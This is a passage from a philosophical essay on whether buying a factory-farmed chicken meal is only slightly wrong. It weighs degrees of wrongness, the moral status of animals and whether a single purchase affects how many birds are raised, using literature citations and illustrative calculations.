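If we accept Sinhababu's scale, "buying the chicken is slightly wrong" can be literally true. But his examples show how easily a comparison can make an act look slight. Burgling a friend's house is a small matter next to blowing up a cinema. Someone who calls the chicken meal slightly wrong may be comparing it with murder, and nearly everything people do wrong in an ordinary week is slight compared with murder. Comparing the meal with acts of roughly its own size, such as breaking a promise to a friend or kicking a dog, would be more informative.

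### Partly right and partly wrong

Peterson, in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, defends a different kind of degree. He thinks some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong, rather than entirely one or the other. He supports this partly with surveys of how people use the words "right" and "wrong", and partly with an argument about conflicts between reasons.

Suppose total wellbeing and equality both matter morally, and neither is just a means to the other. Peterson considers three ways of distributing wellbeing between two people, Alice and Bob.

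| Act | Alice | Bob | Total | Difference | How right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 1 | 100 | 98 | about 0.5 |
| B | 50 | 49 | 99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 |

Act A produces the most wellbeing, and act C produces perfect equality. Act B is best in neither respect but comes very close in both. Since no act is best in both respects, none is entirely right. Peterson suggests that B might be almost entirely right, with a score of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, while A and C are each roughly half right and half wrong.

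The numbers are only illustrative, but C's score is hard to believe. Giving Alice and Bob nothing seems much worse than half right, even though it treats them equally. Peterson could give equality less weight, but C would still be right to some degree as long as equality counts independently.

He holds the unusual view that when no option is entirely right, you should choose at random. If one act is right to degree 0.6 and the other to degree 0.4, you should give the first a 60% chance and the second a 40% chance. Suppose that buying the chickpeas is right to degree 0.9 and buying the chicken to degree 0.1. The buyer should then choose at random each time, and over the years she would have chicken about one time in ten.

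Some people who are cutting down on meat eat roughly like this, but Peterson's rule is a poor justification for it. Suppose you can bet either that a die will land on 1 to 4 or that it will land on 5 or 6. If you always choose the first bet, you win two times in three. If you choose it two times in three and the second bet otherwise, you win five times in nine. Peterson thinks his rule does better when one choice leads to others. But for a single lunch, it's hard to see why the buyer should ever choose the option she has much less reason to choose.

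### Ranked advice and doing one's best

Howard-Snyder likes the idea of degrees but objects to how Peterson explains them. On his view, as she understands it, an act is partly right only if a reason for it and a reason against it both still affect the verdict once we have considered everything else. So if only one thing mattered morally, such as total wellbeing, every act would be entirely right or entirely wrong.

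She gives the example of a man who urges his family to become vegan because he believes in animal rights. They see his point but say he is going too far. He could give up, or he could suggest cutting out all meat except fish, or having a meatless day or two each week. He would then be giving them a ranked list of options and encouraging them to go as high as they can. If they choose the second of ten options, she says, their behavior is more right than before, but not as right as it could be. These degrees of rightness do not require more than one moral aspect.

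Howard-Snyder expects Peterson to reply that giving up everything but fish seems partly right only because the family have other reasons to eat fish, such as pleasure or health. She answers with the ten buttons, this time at $1,000 for each life saved. Someone who pays $9,000 to save nine people now seems to do something good, though not perfect. If the cost were a moral reason against saving the tenth person, then paying $10,000 to save all ten would be partly wrong, when in fact it is heroic.

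This shows that a cost to oneself doesn't make a generous act partly wrong, but not that the vegan's list ranks acts by how *right* they are. Norcross could offer the same list as a ranking from better to worse. Howard-Snyder also appeals to the degrees of blame and punishment, which gives her a reason to talk about wrongness, but someone who thinks an act's wrongness needn't match the blame it deserves will want a further argument.

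Howard-Snyder's other objection is that a person who does the best she can does something entirely right, even if there was a reason against doing it. She adapts Ross's story of the broken appointment. Joe is driving to a lunch he has promised to attend when a child runs into the road and, through no fault of his own, he hits the child. He should obviously stay and help. On Peterson's view, helping is slightly less than entirely right because Joe breaks his promise, and he should apparently toss a coin heavily weighted towards helping. Howard-Snyder thinks that would be crazy advice.

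In another case, a rescuer saves three people from one rock, and a fourth person drowns on another rock before she can reach him. If she acted partly wrongly, someone should be able to tell her how she could have done better, but nobody can. Joe may regret missing the lunch, but that doesn't show that he acted partly wrongly, since he would also regret missing it because of a flood. Ross's idea of compunction describes such feelings without assuming a wrong to explain them.

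Peterson can insist that a verdict should reflect every relevant reason, so helping the child when it means breaking a promise shouldn't get the same verdict as helping when it doesn't. But we can mark that difference without calling the rescue even slightly wrong. We can say that Joe acted rightly and that there was a weak reason against what he did.

An act that is partly wrong need not be only slightly wrong. A general who has to sacrifice either a village or a regiment may do something half right and half wrong that he will never forgive himself for. Conversely, a man who snaps a colleague's pencil out of spite has no good reason to do it, so his act is entirely wrong, though the wrong is minor.

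On Peterson's view, whether buying the chicken meal is entirely or only partly wrong depends on which considerations count separately. If only total wellbeing matters, including that of birds, and the chickpeas produce more of it, then buying the chicken is entirely wrong, however small the difference. If the buyer's pleasure and the bird's suffering count separately, then buying it is partly right. Peterson could count them separately, since he allows self-interest to conflict with morality as a separate source of reasons. But her pleasure might make the purchase only 1% right and 99% wrong, and calling it "partly wrong" would then be very misleading.

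### Borderline cases

An act can also fall between right and wrong because those words are vague. The philosopher Tom Dougherty, whom Peterson discusses, asks how late a noisy party may go on. Making noise is acceptable at eight in the evening and wrong at three in the morning, but at midnight there may be no definite answer. Neighbours can sometimes solve the problem themselves. If they all come to accept parties until midnight, and everyone knows this, such parties become acceptable.

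Miriam Schoenfield describes a case that no convention could settle so easily, a long series of abortions in which each fetus is a day older than the one before. We can suppose that the first abortion is permissible and the last is wrong. It is hard to believe that a single day makes the difference, or a single minute if we make the steps smaller. But if no step makes a difference, the last abortion must be permissible too. Philosophers call this a sorites series, after the Greek word for a heap, because the same puzzle arises if you remove grains from a heap of sand one at a time.

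Some philosophers think such a series contains a sharp line that we can't find. Others think our words don't settle where the line is. Schoenfield argues that moral vagueness is in the world itself, and would remain even if we knew everything and spoke a perfect language. Peterson adds that a grey area doesn't have to be vague. If an act were somewhat right and somewhat wrong whenever two of the agent's duties conflicted, and entirely right or entirely wrong otherwise, the grey area could have sharp edges.

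An abortion in the middle of Schoenfield's series need not be a small wrong. On one view, the moral reasons against abortion grow steadily as the fetus develops, so the first wrong abortions are only slightly wrong. On another, the fetus acquires a right to life at some stage that has no exact beginning, and killing it from then on is very seriously wrong. On this second view, a borderline abortion is a borderline case of a grave wrong. The same could be true of killing a person to save nineteen others, if nobody can say exactly how many lives would justify it.

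We can arrange chicken meals in a series too. The first bird comes from an industrial farm, and each later bird has had a minute more outdoors and a slightly healthier body, until the last has had a long and pleasant life in somebody's garden. Perhaps there is no definite point at which buying them stops being wrong. But the standard case is the industrially farmed bird at the bad end, so if buying any bird in the series is clearly wrong, buying that one is. The same is true if we vary the buyer's need, from a starving woman with nothing else to eat to a well-off one who likes the taste.

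A series of animals gives a less clear result. Suppose we line up the animals people eat, from oysters through prawns and chickens to pigs, and ask whether a diner's enjoyment could justify making each one suffer for weeks. Many people will say yes for oysters, because they doubt that oysters suffer at all, and no for pigs. Chickens are somewhere in between, and a person may be unsure whether buying one is wrong because she doesn't know how much a chicken's pain matters.

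## How much harm to an animal counts

Many people who call the chicken meal slightly wrong would say this is because the victim is only a chicken. Almost nobody would call it a small wrong to keep a child the way industrial farms keep chickens, so if the wrong to the chicken is small, something about the chicken must make it so.

"Only a chicken" can mean that a bird suffers less than a person would in the same situation. A man locked in a shed for a day may fear that nobody will ever find him and have nightmares about it for years, while a hen may only be hungry and bored. The phrase can also mean that the bird's suffering counts for less even when it is just as bad. Almost everyone can accept the first claim, but philosophers disagree about whether equal suffering can count unequally.

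### From equal consideration to none

DeGrazia (2009), in *Moral Vegetarianism from a Very Broad Basis*, sorts views by whether they give an animal's interest as much weight as a similar human interest, less weight, or no weight of its own.

Singer argues in *Animal Liberation Now* that if a pig and a child suffer to the same degree, their suffering has equal weight. He doesn't think this means treating them alike. Concern for children requires us to teach them to read, while concern for pigs may require only that we leave them with other pigs, with enough food and room to run about. He calls giving priority to our own species speciesism, and compares it to giving priority to our own race or sex.

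People often reply that humans matter more because they can reason and plan. Singer answers that some animals reason better than a newborn baby. He also cites studies led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola in which people chose between helping a human and a chimpanzee. Even when told that the chimpanzee had the more advanced mind, 66% helped the human, which suggests that mental ability isn't people's real reason for favoring humans.

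DeGrazia describes two ways of giving animals' interests less weight. On a two-tier view, the interests of persons get full weight and those of all other animals that can feel get less. On a sliding scale, the weight of an animal's interests rises with the complexity of its mind, perhaps reaching full weight at personhood.

Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, defends a graded view of this kind. He argues that the features that make a being matter at all, such as its capacities for thought and feeling, come in degrees, so we should expect beings with more of them to matter more. Awkwardly, a slightly cleverer person would then matter slightly more than her neighbour. Kagan thinks we can avoid this by asking which rules would work for people with limited knowledge and memory. He doubts that such people could use more than about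 half a dozen levels of moral status, and all ordinary adults would share one of them.

Kagan is less clear about where chickens belong. In one illustrative list, he puts most birds with fish and reptiles, below rabbits and cows, but in another he puts chickens alongside rabbits. He is much surer that a lower status doesn't excuse how people treat animals now, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

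At one extreme, Hsiao (2015), in *In Defense of Eating Meat*, accepts that a chicken's pain is bad for the chicken but denies that it is morally bad. He compares it to the harm that cutting does to a flower or a virus does to a computer, which doesn't matter morally. He thinks morality is a code for beings who can understand reasons and act on them, and that only such beings have moral status. He includes babies because they belong to a kind whose nature is to reason, even if they can't do so yet.

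Hsiao is right that only a reasoning being can follow a moral code, but a code can also protect those who can't follow it. For example, only drivers can obey a speed limit, but it exists partly to protect toddlers. Hsiao's comparison of animals with flowers is also weak, because nothing feels bad to a flower. Hsiao replies that feelings only give a being more ways to fare well or badly, but many people will think that feelings are what make harming an animal different from harming a flower.

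Hsiao does condemn cruelty, including inflicting more pain than producing food requires, but only because of what it does to the people who inflict it. If buying the chicken were slightly wrong for that reason, the wrongness would depend on the buyer's character, not on how much the bird counts.

### Whether pain matters less in the less intelligent

Equal and unequal weights lead to very different verdicts, so anyone who defends unequal weight needs a reason for it. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks it is obvious that the suffering of intelligent beings matters much more. Replying to him on Econlib, an economics website, Huemer asks us to imagine putting a hand on a hot stove. The pain is bad, and it is hard to see how being a fast learner could be part of the reason. He also argues that if two people have equally bad headaches and you have one aspirin, you should not give it to one of them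 for having a higher IQ.

Huemer's best example is a hospital that has run out of anaesthetic. The doctors instead offer you a drug that would lower your intelligence so much that your pain would supposedly not matter. Nobody would accept it, because they would still feel every cut.

These cases refute the idea that lower intelligence makes pain less bad for the one who feels it. They are a weaker objection to Kagan's view. He assigns both headache sufferers the same level of moral status, and he could say that a patient who loses her mental abilities for an afternoon keeps the status of a person. He could also grant that a hen's pain is as bad for her as an equal pain would be for you, and claim only that other people have less reason to prevent it.

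A harder case for him is a human being whose thoughts have never been, and will never be, more complex than a pig's. In *Eating meat*, McMahan describes asking his students what gives humans a higher status than animals. They name abilities such as self-consciousness, then add the potential to develop those abilities so that children are included. When he points out that some people with severe cognitive impairments have never had that potential, none of the students will say that these people's suffering matters less.

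Kagan thinks that people whose minds are similar to those of animals have a higher status than the animals, because they could have been persons, but probably a lower status than ours. He admits that most people will find this hard to accept. It is a serious problem for his view, although Singer's view has a problem too, since it implies that a rat's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a child.

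### Why death may count for less than pain

The bird in the standard case both suffers and dies young, and there may be a good reason to discount its death that does not apply to its suffering. McMahan's *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* starts from the assumption that, at least in most cases, how strongly an act of killing is pro tanto wrong depends on how bad the death is for the victim.

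The simplest measure of how bad a death is would be the amount of good life the victim loses. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, objects that on this measure the worst time to die is immediately after starting to exist. If we begin to exist at conception, a newly fertilised egg would suffer a greater misfortune by dying than a woman of twenty. He thinks we should also ask how closely the victim, at the time of death, is connected by memories, plans and hopes to the later self who would have enjoyed that life. He calls this the time-relative interest account, because it measures the interest a being has, at a given time, in what happens to it later.

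The effect can be large. Suppose a young woman would have had fifty more good years, and a hen seven more, each with a tenth as much good as one of hers. The woman loses about seventy times as much as the hen. If we also multiply by the strength of the connections, say 0.9 for the woman and 0.1 for the hen, her death is about 640 times as bad as the hen's. These numbers are invented, and McMahan doesn't say how the two factors combine. But a hen who lives mostly in the present clearly has a weaker interest in next year than the woman does.

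The hen's pain today needs no such discount, because she is fully connected to herself today. Pain a few weeks away is harder to weigh. Suppose an animal will soon die painlessly unless we save it. If we do, it will have a few pleasant days, then five years without much feeling either way, then weeks of agony. On the simple version of the account, the animal has a strong interest in the pleasant days and only a weak one in avoiding the distant agony. This implies that perhaps we should save it, which seems plainly wrong.

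McMahan's solution relies on the common belief that we have a reason not to create a miserable being but no similar reason to create a happy one. He thinks that keeping alive a being with hardly any ties to its future is much like creating a new one. Its future misery therefore counts in full, while the future happiness it would lose by dying counts for little. So a newly hatched chick's weak ties to its later self may make its death a smaller loss, but they are no reason to discount the pain in its legs five weeks later.

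This gives some support to people who object to factory farming but not to eating animals that farmers have raised well and killed painlessly. McMahan (2008) still thinks they are probably mistaken. *Eating animals the nice way* weighs an animal's remaining life against the pleasure of twenty diners. Each diner gains only the difference in pleasure between eating meat and eating something else, and only for a few minutes. The animal would have had several more years of meals, which it would have enjoyed too.

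His conclusion is less secure for chickens than for pigs, which he thinks are more closely tied to their futures. But if it holds, killing a well-kept chicken is a good candidate for an act that is only slightly wrong. He doubts that animals have the rights that protect persons, because most of us would let doctors kill a chimpanzee, but not a third child, to save two children with its organs. Without a right that protects every life equally, killing a hen can be less wrong when she loses less. If she loses only a little more than the diners gain, killing her may be only slightly wrong.

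The standard case is different, because most of the harm is suffering. McMahan argues that a buyer can't defend the killing of an industrially farmed bird by saying that death is good for it, because we have to compare its death with the life it would have had if people had treated it properly. Similarly, a jailer who tortures a prisoner can't excuse killing him by saying that it ended his misery.

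### What a discount does to the verdict

Even if a chicken's pain counts for less than an equal pain in a person, McMahan argues that causing it still needs a justification, because even harming the guilty needs one. If you can stop an enemy soldier by injuring him slightly, you may not cripple him just to make him easier to guard. So harm must be *necessary*, meaning that there is no much gentler way to get the same benefit, and *proportionate*, meaning that it is not excessive for the good it does.

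He applies the test of proportion to a pig that provides a hundred meals after six to twelve months of misery. That is at least a day or two of misery for each meal, and he asks whether the extra pleasure of one meal could outweigh it. He argues that the answer is the same even if we count an animal's pain at a tenth of a person's. We could justify causing a person only a tiny amount of suffering to give other people a nicer dinner, and ten times a tiny amount is still small.

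A larger discount can change the answer. Suppose one chicken meal causes a bird fifty hours of leg pain, and the buyer would put up with at most five minutes of the same pain to have the chicken instead of the chickpeas. We can then measure the harm and the pleasure in minutes of a person's pain, and call a wrong slight if the harm exceeds the pleasure by no more than ten minutes. These numbers are invented, and we compare the chicken only with the chickpeas.

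| Weight of the bird's pain | Same as hurting a person for | Harm minus pleasure | Buying the chicken is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 hours | 2,995 minutes | more than slightly wrong |
| 1/10 | 5 hours | 295 minutes | more than slightly wrong |
| 1/100 | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | more than slightly wrong |
| 1/300 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | slightly wrong |
| 1/600 | 5 minutes | 0 | permissible |
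| 1/1,000 | 3 minutes | −2 minutes | permissible |

The wrong shrinks as the weight given to the bird's pain falls, and the meal is slightly wrong only if that weight lies between 1/600 and 1/200. Below 1/600, the chicken is the better choice. In general, if *H* is the bird's pain, *P* the diner's pleasure and *S* the largest wrong that still counts as slight, the weight has to be more than *P*/*H* and no more than (*P* + *S*)/*H* for the meal to be slightly wrong.

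The lower limit depends on how much more the buyer enjoys the chicken. If she enjoyed the chickpeas just as much, giving the bird's pain any weight above zero would make buying the chicken at least slightly wrong, because she would be causing pain without gaining any extra pleasure. McMahan suspects that many people are close to this position. Of the hundreds of vegetarians and vegans he has known, only a few thought that giving up meat had made food less enjoyable. Someone who barely prefers chicken can therefore think that birds count for almost nothing and still consistently call buying chicken slightly wrong.

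The band also moves if hurting someone is worse than failing to help. Suppose we may hurt others only when this does at least ten times as much good as harm, and that this rule covers chickens. The duty not to hurt the bird is then ten times as strong as the table assumes. On the gap view, buying the chicken is now slightly wrong only if the weight is between 1/6,000 and 1/2,000. At a weight of 1/1,000, buying it is permissible according to the table but more than slightly wrong under the stricter rule. Kagan mentions a possible view on which people have rights that limit what we may do for the greater good, while animals' interests are simply counted as part of that good. Someone who holds this view can use the table unchanged.

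### Choosing the weight

In Huemer's *Dialogues on Ethical Vegetarianism*, a meat-eater says that animals' interests matter at least a thousand times less than ours. His vegetarian friend points out that, even at a thousand times less, the meat industry would be as bad as torturing and killing 56 million people a year. The meat-eater then says he meant a million times less. When asked whether he is "just picking numbers for convenience", he thinks briefly and says he finds no bias in himself.

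On the numbers in the table, both of his weights make the meal permissible. Someone who wants to call it *slightly* wrong has to choose a weight in between, and needs a reason for that choice other than the verdict she wants.

Kagan's theory doesn't yet give weights for particular animals, and he thinks we are still very much in the dark about how to extend moral theory to them. When he uses numbers to illustrate levels of moral status, one of his scales runs from 1 down to 0.1. A weight of 0.1 would make the meal as bad as hurting a stranger for about five hours, which is more than slightly wrong.

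She could instead work out the weight from cases unrelated to her lunch. Caplan thinks it would be fine to build a swimming pool even if this made a den of mice suffer horribly, which suggests a very low weight. Huemer says he would move the mice first. In Huemer's dialogue, the vegetarian asks about boys who burn a cat alive to light a cave because it is slightly more convenient than finding something else to burn, and even the meat-eater finds this "kind of messed up".

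A cat may count for more than a chicken, so DeGrazia's example of pigeons is a closer comparison. At a shooting festival held in Hegins, Pennsylvania, until 1998, participants shot at some 5,000 pigeons a year. Most of the birds they hit didn't die at once, and some people killed the wounded by stamping on them or tearing off their heads. DeGrazia thinks no morally serious person would deny that at least some of this was wrong, and that it wronged the pigeons themselves. Most people would surely call it more than slightly wrong. If a pigeon's pain had a weight of 1/300, two days of agony from a shot wing would matter about as much as ten minutes of the same agony in a person.

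She could reply that the participants' cruelty is what shocks us, and that it tells us little about how much pigeons count. That's fair, because a person can be vicious while doing little harm. We can remove the cruelty by imagining a farmer who knows that one of his hens has a broken leg and leaves her in pain for two days because he doesn't want to miss the football. He doesn't enjoy her pain, and the harm and the benefit are about the same as in the table. Anyone who thinks he does something quite seriously wrong can't put the standard case in the band simply because its victim is a chicken.

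Some people will say that the farmer's neglect is only slightly wrong too. They pass the test, because they have applied the same weight to a case in which they have nothing to gain. Others may be so sure that the chicken meal is slightly wrong that they set the weight to match. This is not improper in itself, and philosophers do something similar when they work out the strength of the duty not to kill from the number of lives that would justify a killing. But a weight chosen this way can't count as evidence for the verdict it was chosen to fit. Judgements about meat are also a poor starting point, because most of the people making them eat it. McMahan considers our intuitions about animals' status almost wholly unreliable, because self-interest and religious belief have shaped them.

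Calling the chicken meal slightly wrong also requires more precision than calling it seriously wrong or permissible. Singer, in *All Animals Are Equal*, concedes that we probably can't compare the suffering of different species exactly, but argues that we don't need to when the animals' interests are obviously much greater than ours. Someone who thinks the meal is seriously wrong doesn't need to know whether harm to the bird counts half or a twentieth as much as the same harm to a human, and someone who thinks it permissible doesn't need to choose between a thousandth and a millionth. A person who says "slightly wrong" because of the bird's low status has to be right to within a factor of three. She could allow a wider range by counting larger wrongs as slight, but if these included causing a stranger an hour of pain, few people would still call them slight.

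She might do better to question the table's figure of fifty hours, which is right only if her purchase causes all the pain that went into her meal. If it caused only ten minutes of pain, buying the chicken would be only slightly wrong even if a bird's pain counted as much as a person's.

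## From billions of animals to one purchase

Huemer's case against the middle verdict in *The Conscience of a Human Being* rests on the number of animals. People slaughter 74 billion a year, and Huemer thinks it a plausible guess that ten years of factory farming cause more pain than humans have felt in all of history. Even if animals' suffering counted for only a thousandth as much as ours, he would still call the industry one of the world's most serious problems. If he is right, the industry is not a small wrong. But the buyer of one chicken meal doesn't run the industry, so we still need to know how much of the harm she causes.

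### The total and one person's share

The total has grown since Huemer wrote. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) puts it at about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, or more than ten for every person alive. That was 1.85% more than the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87%. (The figure leaves out fish, which the United Nations counts by weight.)

Most of these animals are chickens. American plants slaughtered 9.58 billion young chickens in 2025 and got 48 billion pounds of meat from them, about five pounds per bird, according to the US Department of Agriculture's *Poultry Slaughter 2025 Summary* (2026). The department's *Animal protein continues to be plentiful for U.S. consumers* (2026) forecasts 105.6 pounds of chicken per person for 2026, or roughly 21 birds each.

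Skoble objects to adding up pains because by the same reasoning it would be wrong for him to clear a hornets' nest from his attic. But even if we allow the addition, a huge total doesn't show whether the harm per meal is tiny or large. Suppose each American chicken felt a single second of pain in its life. The national total would still be about 300 years of pain every year, but a meal that uses a tenth of a bird would account for only a tenth of a second.

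Dividing the total by the number of meals gives an average, which may be misleading. The buyer needs to know what would have happened if she had bought the chickpeas instead, and perhaps every bird would have lived and died exactly as it did.

### A small chance of a large harm

Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, imagines Fred, who can no longer taste chocolate after a car accident. The only remedy is a hormone that puppies' brains produce after months of severe suffering. Fred keeps twenty-six puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them and butchers one a week. He takes no pleasure in their pain, and he would gladly get the hormone some other way. Nearly everyone thinks Fred's behaviour is abominable. Norcross finds no morally relevant difference between Fred and people who knowingly buy factory-farmed meat.

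One apparent difference is that Fred would spare his puppies by giving up chocolate, while the meat industry is too large for one customer to affect. Norcross first replies with another story, in which a friend takes you to a restaurant in Alabama, where you order the chocolate mousse and find it superb. He then explains that the coffee served with it contains the puppy hormone. Producing the hormone is now the state's leading industry, so a second helping wouldn't hurt any more puppies. Norcross thinks no decent person who knew this would order it.

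Most people will agree, but we can learn little from the story about how wrong it would be to order the second mousse. Someone could refuse it in disgust and still think ordering it would be much less wrong than running Fred's basement.

Norcross also replies that the buyer may well make a difference. Suppose Americans who eat chicken each eat 25 birds a year, and the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 of them give up chicken. Each group of 10,000 spares 250,000 birds a year. Someone who gives up chicken has a one in 10,000 chance of completing a group, so on average she spares 25 birds a year, the number she used to eat. Norcross made up the figure of 10,000 and says the true one doesn't matter, because completing a larger group would spare more birds. He points out that we would be outraged if an airline flew for a week with broken emergency exits, though the chance that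 anyone would need them is far smaller than one in 10,000.

He adds that a new vegetarian who doesn't complete a group still helps someone else complete it sooner. Kagan applies the same reasoning to a single purchase. If every thousandth chicken sold makes the shop order a thousand more, each buyer has one chance in a thousand of causing a thousand birds to suffer.

### Slack in the supply chain

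In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that this arithmetic is invalid. His counterexample is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets his neighbour burn the rest for heat. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. On Kagan's reasoning, one customer should expect to cause about one more shirt to be printed. But she should expect to cause almost none, because Richard's sales never come near 18,000.

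He thinks meat is similar. Some always goes out of date and becomes dog food, and this waste at every stage absorbs any change in what one person buys. *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?* (Budolfson 2015) argues that even a lifetime of purchases may not affect production. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to breed and feed, and they care more about the cost of feed than about small changes in the price of beef. A vegetarian who converted a hundred people might still not spare a single animal. Buying a steak would then be more like taking it out of a dumpster than cutting it from a live cow.

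Budolfson is right that thresholds alone don't guarantee the result Norcross wants. But whether real buyers are in the position of Richard's customers depends on the market, and Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) argue in *Counting Your Chickens* that they aren't. They start with large numbers of purchases, where there is evidence. Economists estimate that when people buy a million more chickens, farmers raise about 760,000 more. The number is below a million because the extra demand raises the price, and some other people then buy less. The average purchase among the million therefore adds about 0.76 of a bird.

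A particular purchase could still have much less effect than the average one. But a million extra purchases spread across the United States over a week would be fewer than three per supermarket. Isaacs and colleagues find it hard to believe that the first of these purchases does almost nothing while later ones in distant shops do a great deal.

They also argue from the buyer's uncertainty. Richard's customer knows that Richard's sales will fall well short of the 18,000 that would change anything, but nobody knows to within a few million how many of America's nine or ten billion chickens people will buy this year. Even if production changes only in big jumps, a buyer can't tell how close she is to one. If she is 95% confident of the total to within about 20 million birds either way, they calculate that she should expect each bird she buys to add at least 0.68 of a bird to production.

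Waste doesn't change this much. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell wastes more than a careful shop, but its orders rise and fall with its sales in the same way. And if nine out of ten changes in sales never reached the farm, a million purchases would lose nine-tenths of their effect too, which doesn't fit the evidence.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on Richard Yetter Chappell's blog, raises a different problem for Budolfson. If there is enough slack to absorb one person's abstention, there may be enough to absorb the abstention of everyone who could realistically be persuaded to join her. In that case the group has no more reason to abstain than she does. Budolfson himself notices the odd consequence that, if waste excuses the buyer, farmers could make their meat unobjectionable to a utilitarian by raising and wasting even more animals.

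A purchase can also make no difference because somebody else would have made it. Littlejohn (2015), in *Potency and Permissibility*, considers a diner who says that if he doesn't order the last lobster, another customer will. Venkatesh, in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, argues that an act can have no effect because of such substitution, even if tiny chances of large effects count. The diner's excuse is good when the supply is fixed, as it is for one tank of lobsters on one evening. But chicken farmers can raise more birds, and the estimate of 0.76 already accounts for people who buy more chicken when others buy less.

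Most purchases probably have no effect at all. Isaacs and colleagues accept this, but suggest it seems decisive because people tend to round very small chances down to zero. If farmers changed production in blocks of 40,000 birds, someone buying a tenth of a chicken would have about one chance in 526,000 of adding a block.

### The harm to expect from one meal

For the standard case, we need three numbers to estimate the harm:

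expected pain = birds in the meal × extra birds raised per bird bought × hours of pain per bird

If the meal uses half a pound of chicken, bones included, it uses a tenth of a five-pound bird. We can use 0.76 for the market's response. The research group Welfare Footprint estimates how long farm animals spend in pain and grades the pain as annoying, hurtful, disabling or excruciating. Its *The Better Chicken Commitment* estimates that switching to a slower-growing breed would spare each bird at least 33 hours of disabling pain (range 13 to 53). Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* gives the reduction as 67%, which implies that a fast-growing bird spends about 49 hours in disabling pain.

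The buyer should therefore expect to cause 0.1 × 0.76 × 49 = 3.7 hours of disabling pain. That is far less than the fifty hours assumed earlier, which is about what a whole bird suffers. The 3.7-hour estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out all the milder pain.

We can repeat the earlier test, in which the buyer's extra pleasure was worth five minutes of pain and a wrong was slight if the harm exceeded the pleasure by at most ten minutes. The first row of the table uses the numbers above, and each other row changes one of them.

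| Assumption | Birds in the meal | Extra birds per bird bought | Hours of pain per bird | Expected pain | Slightly wrong if the bird's pain has a weight of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.76 | 49 | 3.7 hours | 1/45 to 1/15 |
| Half the portion | 0.05 | 0.76 | 49 | 1.9 hours | 1/22 to 1/7 |
| Weaker market response | 0.1 | 0.25 | 49 | 1.2 hours | 1/15 to 1/5 |
| Almost no market response | 0.1 | 0.001 | 49 | 18 seconds | no weight up to 1 (permissible) |
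| Slower-growing bird | 0.1 | 0.76 | 16 | 1.2 hours | 1/15 to 1/5 |
| Pain for the last fifth of a 40-day life | 0.1 | 0.76 | 192 | 14.6 hours | 1/175 to 1/58 |

(The pleasure stays the same in every row, although a smaller portion might also give less of it. The last row uses Webster's estimate of chronic pain, which may be milder than disabling pain.)

This makes "slightly wrong" easier to defend than it was when the meal caused a bird fifty hours of pain. For someone who gives a bird's pain a tenth of the weight of a person's, the lowest figure on one of Kagan's scales, the harm now exceeds the pleasure by 17 minutes instead of nearly five hours. She could call that slight without stretching the word much.

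For someone who thinks a bird's pain counts as much as a person's, the meal is slightly wrong only if buying a thousand chickens adds between 17 and 51 birds to production. The lowest estimate from Isaacs and colleagues is 680. It therefore matters a great deal whether Budolfson is right that the effect is nearly zero, but ordinary uncertainty about its size matters much less. If a purchase had only a third of the effect that Isaacs and colleagues estimate, the buyer would still cause over an hour of pain.

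### Whether the bird has a complaint

Podgorski, in *The Diner's Defence*, accepts that buying meat causes animals to suffer. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that animals have the same moral status as people. He still thinks the animals often have no grounds for complaint against the buyer, because the only thing she could have done for them was prevent them from existing.

His example is a pig called Dickey, whom a farmer breeds because somebody bought pork. The farmer could have given Dickey a bigger pen or let him live longer, so Dickey has a complaint against the farmer. If the buyer had ordered something else, Dickey would never have been born, which would have been no better for him as long as his life is worth living.

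Podgorski tests this with a case about people. You are about to buy some chocolate when an infallible oracle tells you that your purchase will lead, through a long chain of events, to the birth of a boy named Theodore. His parents will abuse him and he will die young, but he will be glad to have lived. Podgorski doesn't think it would be wrong to buy the chocolate. But if Theodore were going to exist anyway and your purchase would only make the abuse worse, buying the chocolate would clearly be wrong.

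The judgement about Theodore is plausible partly because the chocolate has nothing to do with his abuse. Suppose instead that a workshop breeds children to sew shirts, beats them and kills them at fifteen, and that their lives are barely worth living. Many people would think it wrong to buy a shirt there, even if the only effect of each order were to cause another child to exist. Podgorski can answer that the purchase is wrong for a reason other than harm, such as complicity. He allows that such reasons may apply to meat, but he thinks they are generally weaker than the reason not to harm, so meat-eaters may do something "less morally bad" than their critics say. This leads directly to the middle verdict, because on this view the farmer commits the grave wrong and the buyer only a lesser one.

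This route may not work in the standard case, because Podgorski's defence covers only animals whose lives are worth living. He thinks the lives of hens in battery cages fall far short of that, and he doesn't give a verdict on chickens raised for meat. Welfare Footprint's estimate of the pain that a slower breed would avoid implies that a fast-growing bird suffers about 316 hours of hurtful pain in its life, in addition to the 49 hours of disabling pain. Together these would fill more than a third of its forty days. The estimate for hurtful pain is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right, it is hard to believe that life in a crowded shed offers enough to make up for the pain.

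Consequentialists who care about total welfare think that a life makes the world worse if it contains more pain than pleasure, and better if it contains more pleasure than pain, regardless of who can complain. If chickens' lives were worth living, buying a chicken could even be good, provided that nothing better was available.

### Chicken and beef

Podgorski thinks the best case for his defence is beef, because a typical American beef animal spends about seven months, half its life, grazing. The expected harm of buying beef is also low, because each animal yields so much meat. USDA (2026) reports that 2.17 million cattle yielded 1.93 billion pounds of beef in February 2026, or about 890 pounds each. Half a pound of beef is about 1/1,780 of an animal, while half a pound of chicken is a tenth of one.

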